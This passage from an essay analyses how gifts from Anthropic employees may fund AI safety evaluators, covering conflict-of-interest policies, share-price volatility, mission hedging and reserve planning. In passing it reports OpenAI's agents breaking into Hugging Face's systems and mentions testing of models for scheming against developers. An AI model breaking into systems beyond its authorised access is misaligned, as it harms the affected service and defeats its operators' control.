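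This is one of Karnofsky's reasons for making review compulsory only at a very high level of capability. A reviewer chosen by Anthropic would have great credibility, and the company could hardly answer an unfair review without revealing secrets. He wanted to gain experience before promising to accept the results. But the delay gave Anthropic's staff time to donate to possible reviewers. A group that hopes to review Anthropic may need to start refusing its employees' money years before being asked to do a review.

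Anthropic's listing creates a smaller problem, because many people will now own its shares through an index fund without having chosen to. The policy has no stated exception for this. Coefficient Giving exempts index and mutual funds from its own rules on staff investments, and Anthropic could sensibly do the same. It shouldn't exempt an organization that buys AI stocks deliberately, as Epoch AI does with part of its money.

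### Three gifts under the rules

Suppose three gifts arrive in June 2027. Victor, the later Anthropic hire, gives $5,000 from his salary. Hannah recommends a $2 million grant from her donor-advised fund, and $500,000 of the grant came from her shares and $1.5 million from Anthropic's three-for-one match. A pooled fund sends $500,000 without naming its contributors, some of whom work at Anthropic.

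| Organization | Victor's $5,000 | Hannah's $2 million | The pooled fund's $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses, if it knows about Hannah | Accepts, unless an AI company employee directed the grant |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Probably refuses | Unclear |
| AVERI | Accepts | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| Epoch AI | Can accept, and wouldn't list it | Can accept, and would list it | Can accept, and would list the fund |
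| FAR AI | Can accept | Can probably accept outside the 10% limit | Can accept |

METR's rule works best on Victor, whose gift matters least, because he would have to ignore a notice on the donation page to break it. METR still may not be able to check every small donor. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the platform Every.org combines donations and passes them on in batches, so METR probably depends partly on donors' honesty.

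Hannah's gift is easier to hide, because firms that run donor-advised funds usually let donors choose whether the charity learns their names. If Hannah withheld hers, METR could receive $2 million from a fund it had never dealt with and not know that the money came from an Anthropic employee. Tarbell's limit on anonymous gifts would prevent this, because it requires a name for any amount above $10,000. METR's wording and Tarbell's limit would work better together than either does alone.

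The match makes Hannah's gift harder to classify, because FAR AI would have to decide whether a fund that passes on $1.5 million of Anthropic's money is "acting on behalf of" Anthropic. The fund probably isn't, because Hannah chose the recipient. But a group that limits company money to 10% of its revenue might still want to count the matched part toward the limit.

Most of these rules don't cover donations made through a pooled fund. METR lists the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, among its supporters. Suppose Anthropic's staff supplied $1 million of a $10 million fund, which then granted METR $500,000. Their share of the grant would be $50,000, although none of them chose METR. METR's rule allows this, which is reasonable because those employees can't withdraw their money from METR without also withdrawing it from everything else the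 fund supports. If one employee had supplied $8 million, the fund's managers would have good reason to keep that person happy, and METR should want to know about it.

### What the remedies cost and prevent

Refusing all gifts from AI company staff is the only rule that removes the hope of future gifts. An evaluator that decides case by case still has a reason to please engineers who might give next year. An organization that refuses these gifts loses the money and becomes more dependent on Good Ventures. It may also still have other ties to the companies. METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it tests, and a company could withdraw that access after a harsh report much more easily than hundreds of employees could agree to stop giving. METR discloses this, and it could hardly test the models without access.

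A limit on each source lets a group keep some of the money. If other donors give *M* dollars and a company's staff may supply at most a fraction *c* of the total, the most they can give is

*cM*/(1 − *c*)

If an organization raises $5 million from other donors, a limit of 10% of its budget allows about $560,000 from AI company staff, and a 25% limit allows about $1.7 million. METR's old limit of just under half would have allowed almost $5 million. The limit has to cover all of a company's employees together, because otherwise ten Anthropic engineers could each give 10% and supply the whole budget. A group with a 10% limit could survive losing all of its Anthropic donors at once, so it has less reason to soften a report.

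Selling donated shares quickly costs almost nothing. An evaluator holding $2 million of Anthropic stock would lose $100,000 if its own report lowered the share price by 5%, and selling the shares first avoids that loss. It also means the group doesn't have to decide who votes the shares. Donor-advised funds usually sell the stock anyway, so a quick-sale rule mainly matters for groups that receive shares directly. Selling doesn't address the next gift, whose size will still depend on Anthropic's share price.

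Disclosure also takes little effort, but groups often do it badly. Under Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold, 20 engineers from one company could give $60,000 each, and none of the $1.2 million would appear on the list. Publishing a yearly total for each company's staff would fix this without naming anyone, which matters to donors who fear retaliation from their employer. Bak-Coleman quotes a useful test from METR's conflict policy for its own staff. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. If so, disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem, and the conflicted person should stay out of the assessment.

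Pooled funds can separate donors from recipients if donors can't choose the grants and the people who do choose them own no AI shares. It also helps if recipients don't know who gave to the fund. The drawback is that engineers who donate can no longer use their own knowledge to pick good projects, which is one of the main reasons to want them as donors. The fund's managers also need repeat donations, so they may avoid grants that would annoy donors. A fund could reduce that pressure by asking for five years of donations at the start.

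Government funding does not come from AI company donors. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own reasons to want lenient reports, especially if they are trying to attract AI companies, and they can cut funding after an election.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an industry-wide fund for evaluations, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start with its members' money. The fund would resemble the fees that pay for nuclear inspectors, except that contributions would be voluntary. A voluntary fund is quicker to set up than compulsory fees, which would need a law, but a member that disliked the results could stop paying. Under either system, someone other than the companies would have to choose the evaluators, or the companies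 would still in effect be hiring them.

The most practical approach for an evaluator in 2027 is to refuse the same funding METR refuses and take money from several governments and from pooled funds that publish how much AI company staff have contributed.

### The case for accepting gifts openly

Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, makes the best case for accepting gifts from AI company staff. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he says that AVERI's donors from AI companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Refusing their gifts would turn away some of the people with the best reasons to think audits are necessary.

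AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of the funding. Hannah's $2 million would be about a fifth of the new total.

AVERI can accept gifts from AI company staff more safely than METR can because it doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. It studies how audits should work and publishes its reasoning, which anyone can criticize. Still, a group that helps write auditing standards could make them too easy for its donors' employers to meet. AVERI could reduce that risk by publishing how much each company's staff have given. It currently says only that "several" current and former employees have donated, so outsiders can't tell whether they gave $10,000 or $3 million.

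Other industries accept much more direct payments. Listed companies pay the accountants who audit them, and they continued to do so after the United States responded to the Enron scandal by creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage would like something similar for AI. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, also wants AI evaluation to follow larger, well-established industries, as it explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The comparison supports accepting some money from people with a stake in the outcome, but accountants, unlike AI evaluators so far, work under detailed legal standards and can lose their licenses.

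An organization that refuses money from AI company staff can still face suspicion over its other funders. Tarbell refuses such money, but Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* drew attention to Coefficient and the other nonprofits that pay for Tarbell's journalists.

Refusing gifts from AI company staff also worsens the concentration of funding among a few sources, which more donors would help reduce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about their models. The companies had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recur among the funders of the outside work, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss any employee gifts made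 through an anonymous fund.

Groups without a rule should write one before the main lock-up release in May 2027. A 10% limit is much easier to agree on before anyone has offered money than after a friend at Anthropic has offered $2 million and the group is short of money for salaries.

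## What happens to the funding when AI share prices rise or fall

Anthropic's employees have pledged shares rather than dollars, so the money available to AI safety rises and falls with the company's share price. The price rose 48% between 24 November and 3 December 2026, increasing the value of employees' pledges and matching shares from about $66 billion to $97 billion. That increase equals almost 20 years of philanthropic funding for AI safety at the 2026 level, and a fall in the price could erase it just as fast. A reasonable argument for accepting this risk is that AI shares gain most value when AI advances fastest, which may be when safety work matters most. This argument is much weaker when most of the field's donors hold the same shares.

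### The same pledges at different prices

TechCrunch estimated Anthropic-linked giving at $156 billion, using a price of about $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated the total as $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November and $136 billion at the offering price. Employees' pledges and the company's match make up $76 billion of TechCrunch's estimate, or about 800 million shares.

Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, after a low of $75.61 that day (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By 3 December they had closed higher six sessions in a row and reached $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The last column below again assumes that 30% of the employee money goes to AI safety and that donors pay out 10% a year.

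| Share price | Pledges and match | Total including the Public Benefit Fund | AI safety funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $121.04 (3 December close) | $97 billion | $199 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $95 (early on the first day) | $76 billion | $156 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November close) | $70 billion | $144 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $66 billion | $136 billion | $2.0 billion |
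| $60.52 (half the 3 December close) | $48 billion | $99 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $47.50 (half of $95) | $38 billion | $78 billion | $1.1 billion |

Even if share prices fell by 50%, the money available from employees would still be very large compared with the roughly $1.6 billion that philanthropists will give to AI safety in 2026. But a fall that large would hurt groups that had already hired people based on a higher share price.

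(MarketWatch gives Anthropic's market value on 3 December as $1.58 trillion, which looks barely higher than the $1.5 trillion at the IPO. The newer figure leaves out options and stock units that have not yet become shares. Counting them, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion.)

Most employees can't give at any of these prices, because the lock-up covers most of their shares until spring 2027. On 21 December, Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. Billions of other shares become free to sell in the following months, which could push the price down just as the largest gifts become possible. But investors know about both events, so the price may already reflect them.

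Giving could also fall by more than the share price. Suppose Victor, the later hire with 40,000 shares, wants to keep at least $2 million for his family. At $121.04 a share, he can give the 10,000 shares that Anthropic will match and still have $3.6 million, and charities get $2.4 million. If the price halves, his shares are worth $2.4 million, so he gives only about $420,000 and charities get $840,000 with the match. A 50% fall in the price would therefore cut his giving by 65%. Hannah, who has the same number of shares but a three-for-one match, would have the same problem. The richest early employees, who hold most of the stock, would not have this problem, so total giving would probably fall roughly in line with the price.

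### Why many donors can fail at once

An engineer at Anthropic depends on the company for both her salary and her shares. If demand for AI collapsed, her shares could lose most of their value around the same time that she lost her job and forfeited any unvested shares, perhaps including some she had pledged to donate. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, which suggests that it wants recruits to consider this risk.

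A nonprofit that lost an employee's gifts because AI share prices fell would normally turn to its other donors, but many of them own AI shares too. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the field's largest donors, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. They can no longer profit from it personally, but the stake would still provide less money for charity if the share price fell.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder. Shorb expects mid-sized donors to play an outsized role. That would protect a charity if one donor changed her mind, but it would do little against a market crash, because donors who work at Anthropic are all exposed to the same share price.

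Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, goes further and calls independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The description doesn't quite fit Redwood yet, because most of Coefficient's money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. It would fit much better in 2028 if Anthropic's employees are funding a large part of the field by then.

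### The case for keeping AI shares

People with most of their wealth in one company are usually advised to sell some of their shares and diversify. Mission hedging, which means holding investments that do well when a charity's work is most needed, is an argument for diversifying less.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran modeled the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), a paper on how a foundation should invest in companies whose activities it opposes. For example, a foundation that fights oil pollution might have reason to hold oil shares even if its supporters want it to sell them. If oil companies thrive when they drill and pollute more, the shares give the foundation more money when there is more pollution to fight. Hauke Hillebrandt took the idea to effective altruists in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (2018), which drew on an earlier version of Roth Tran's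 paper and extended the reasoning to other causes, including AI safety.

The mathematics is short. Let *W* be a donor's wealth and *V* the good that each donated dollar does. Neither is known in advance, so the donor cares about the average, or expected, value of the two multiplied together:

E[*VW*] = E[*V*]E[*W*] + Cov(*V*, *W*)

The first part is average good per dollar times average wealth. The covariance, Cov(*V*, *W*), is positive if wealth tends to be high when each dollar does the most good, and negative in the opposite case. Two portfolios with the same average wealth can therefore do different amounts of good.

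Suppose an AI boom is as likely as not. A donor who keeps her AI shares has 150 if the boom happens and 50 if it doesn't, while a donor who diversifies has 100 either way.

| | Good per dollar in the boom | Good per dollar otherwise | Expected good, AI shares | Expected good, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work matters more in the boom | 2 | 1 | 175 | 150 |
| A flood of money reaches the field in the boom | 0.8 | 1 | 85 | 90 |

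In the top row, the donor with AI shares does (150 × 2 + 50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 175 units of good. The covariance is 25, which is how many more units she does than the diversified donor. In the bottom row the covariance is −5, and she does 5 fewer. With these wealth figures, keeping the shares is better whenever a dollar does more good in the boom than outside it.

So the dispute is about *V*, which could plausibly rise in a boom. If AI companies' share prices are soaring because their models can do most research jobs, governments may need good safety tests within months, and a donor would much rather have money then than if AI had stalled.

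### Why the argument is weaker for Anthropic's staff

The formula suits a single donor whose gifts are too small to change what an extra dollar achieves. Anthropic's employees, as a group, give enough to change it. If the share price doubles in an AI boom, safety work becomes more important, but thousands of employees also become richer at the same time and offer money to the same few hundred organizations. The best projects then get all the money they can use, so each extra dollar achieves less.

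A rough calculation shows how much more important the work would have to become. Suppose that all of the field's money is in AI shares, and that each doubling of the total does the same amount of good. Going from 100 to 150 in the boom is a smaller proportional change than going from 100 to 50 in the bust. For the gain to outweigh the loss,

*a* × ln(150/100) > ln(100/50)

where *a* is how many times as important the work is in the boom. This requires *a* to be above 1.7. That is possible, but it is a much harder test than the one a single small donor faces, for whom any value above 1 is enough.

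Anthropic's share price is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous AI has become. If OpenAI or a Chinese company built a far more powerful model, the danger could rise while Anthropic's shares fell. The shares could also soar because alignment turned out to be easy and customers trusted the product. They can also move against the wider technology market. Canelakes notes that on 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive of Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. A fund holding many AI companies and chip makers would be a better hedge than stock in one of them.

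Money that arrives in the middle of a boom also comes too late for research that should have started three years earlier. An AI safety group needs time to find a manager, train new staff and earn the trust of the governments it advises. If AI advances very quickly, a donor may end up with a fortune and little time to use it.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, estimated in *A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing* (2022) that roughly 5% to 20% of a charitable portfolio should go to mission hedging, after adjusting for risk. The range depends on uncertain inputs, but an Anthropic employee with 90% of her wealth in company stock is far above it. She holds that much because her employer pays her in shares, and mission hedging would be a convenient reason not to diversify.

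Selling the charitable part of her holding costs her less than selling the rest, because a donor-advised fund pays no tax on the gain. If she still wants some exposure to AI, she can ask for part of the account to go into a broad technology fund, where the provider allows it. Mission hedging makes more sense for a donor at a bank or a hospital software firm, because their salary and most of their savings don't depend on AI.

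### What FTX's collapse did to promised grants

AI safety groups have suddenly lost a major funder before. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund promised grants to many effective altruist projects, and FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honor many of its commitments. Some groups had hired people or turned down other money because of those promises.

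Groups that had already received their grants could also lose the money. US bankruptcy law can let a failed company's estate recover gifts the company made while insolvent, even from a charity that knew nothing about the fraud. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million.

Gifts of Anthropic shares carry much less of this risk. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of equity that employees had earned legitimately. The employees own their shares, and a fall in the price doesn't make an earlier gift unlawful. A bankruptcy court might examine a large gift if the donor went bankrupt soon afterwards, but that would affect only that donor's gifts. Transformer also points out that Anthropic has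 a real product and real revenue.

| Where the money is | After a fraud like FTX's | After lawfully earned shares fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Promised but not given | Gone | Worth half as much, if the donor still gives |
| Given, but still in shares | The charity may have to return it | Worth half as much |
| Given and turned into cash | The charity may have to return it | Unaffected |

Nearly all of Anthropic's employee money is still in the top row of the table. The comparison with FTX is therefore less reassuring than it sounds for a nonprofit planning its 2027 budget. Even without fraud, an ordinary market slump can force a group that hired ten researchers because of pledges to lay them off.

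FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic early on. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. Fortune (2025) reports proceeds of $884 million, though that may cover only one of the sales. Two years after the sale, even 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price. The estate had to sell when it did because it had creditors. An employee who owns her shares outright can wait for a bad year to pass, but a charity usually can't because it has salaries to pay.

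### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025, when an Anthropic IPO was still speculation, Kaufman argued that the coming wealth was a reason to donate sooner. If other people will soon give much more to the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own money does more good now than later.

Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and an engineer has $200,000 to give. If she splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If she gives it all this year, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million, which is 9% more this year and 1% less next year. The early money is especially useful if it pays for a manager or an office that the charity will need before it can spend $10 million well.

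The argument still applied in December 2026, because most of the employees' shares were locked up. Tom, the Apple engineer, could split his gift between December and January to get two years of employer matching and still follow the argument, because both halves would reach METR months before the main lock-up release.

Large funders have already acted on similar reasoning, so small donors have less to gain by giving early. Coefficient expects to more than double its AI safety funding in 2026, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends". If Coefficient has filled most of the good funding gaps for 2026, an engineer's early gift will do less good than Kaufman's reasoning suggests. Ideally, large funders would bring spending forward until a dollar did as much good this year as next, but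 nobody knows how close they are to that point.

The argument depends on new donors arriving, so it is strong for a technical research group that Anthropic's staff admire but weak for PauseAI, which may get little of their money in any year. If the share price collapses before May, the donors who gave early will have helped groups grow just before a shortage. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since those groups would need the money even more, but it is a reason to ask whether a charity plans to save some of an early gift.

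### How recipients can plan for unstable income

The cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly is preparing for AI money by removing obstacles to its growth. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers, so the charity raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more of its $15 phones. Nick Allardice, its chief executive, told the Associated Press that he felt "cautious optimism" but couldn't foresee what would happen. An AI safety group could similarly train managers and improve how it selects researchers, which would still be worth doing if the windfall turned out small.

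Hiring is the riskier decision, because salaries continue after a share price falls. Suppose a group has $5 million a year from steady donors, and Anthropic employees start giving it another $2 million a year. It could spend all of the new money on new staff, or only half of it.

| | Spends all of the new money | Spends half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly costs | $7 million | $6 million |
| Added to reserves each year | Nothing | $1 million |
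| Shortfall if the employees' gifts halve | $1 million a year | None |
| Shortfall if the gifts stop | $2 million a year | $1 million a year |

After two good years, the cautious group has $2 million in reserve. It could then lose every Anthropic donor and keep all of its staff for another two years, while the other group would have to cut 29% of its spending at once. These figures assume that the steady donors keep giving the same amount. If much of their $5 million comes from people who also own AI shares, the group needs a larger reserve.

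The $2 million kept in the bank as a precaution could have paid for research, and a group that expects dangerous AI by 2029 may reasonably prefer to do the work now. It can do some of that work and still be cautious by spending the uncertain money on things that are easy to stop, such as computing time, one-year fellowships and contracts with outside researchers, and by hiring permanent staff only with money it has already received.

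Any group that receives shares directly should normally sell them at once. A gift worth $2 million at the close on 23 November would have been worth $1.73 million at the next day's low and $2.76 million on 3 December. A group that kept the shares until then would have done very well, but it would have risked money it needed for payroll. Its future gifts already depend on the same share price, so keeping the shares adds to a risk it can't avoid.

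Pooled funds can reduce the effect of share-price swings on the groups they support. Many university endowments base their yearly spending on their average value over several years, and an AI safety fund could do the same. Suppose a fund is worth $100 million for two years and then falls to $50 million. If it pays out 10% of its current value each year, its grants fall from $10 million to $5 million, but if it pays out 10% of its three-year average, they fall to about $8.3 million, which gives recipients time to adjust. In a long slump, averaging would use up the fund's assets faster than paying out a share of current value, and the fund would eventually have to cut grants further if share prices didn't recover.

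Donors can do even more by promising dollars instead of shares. With Anthropic's match, Hannah can direct 80,000 shares, worth $9.7 million at the 3 December price. If her donor-advised fund could sell them at that price in May 2027 and hold the proceeds in cash, she could promise AI safety groups $1 million a year for nine years, whatever happened to Anthropic's stock afterwards.
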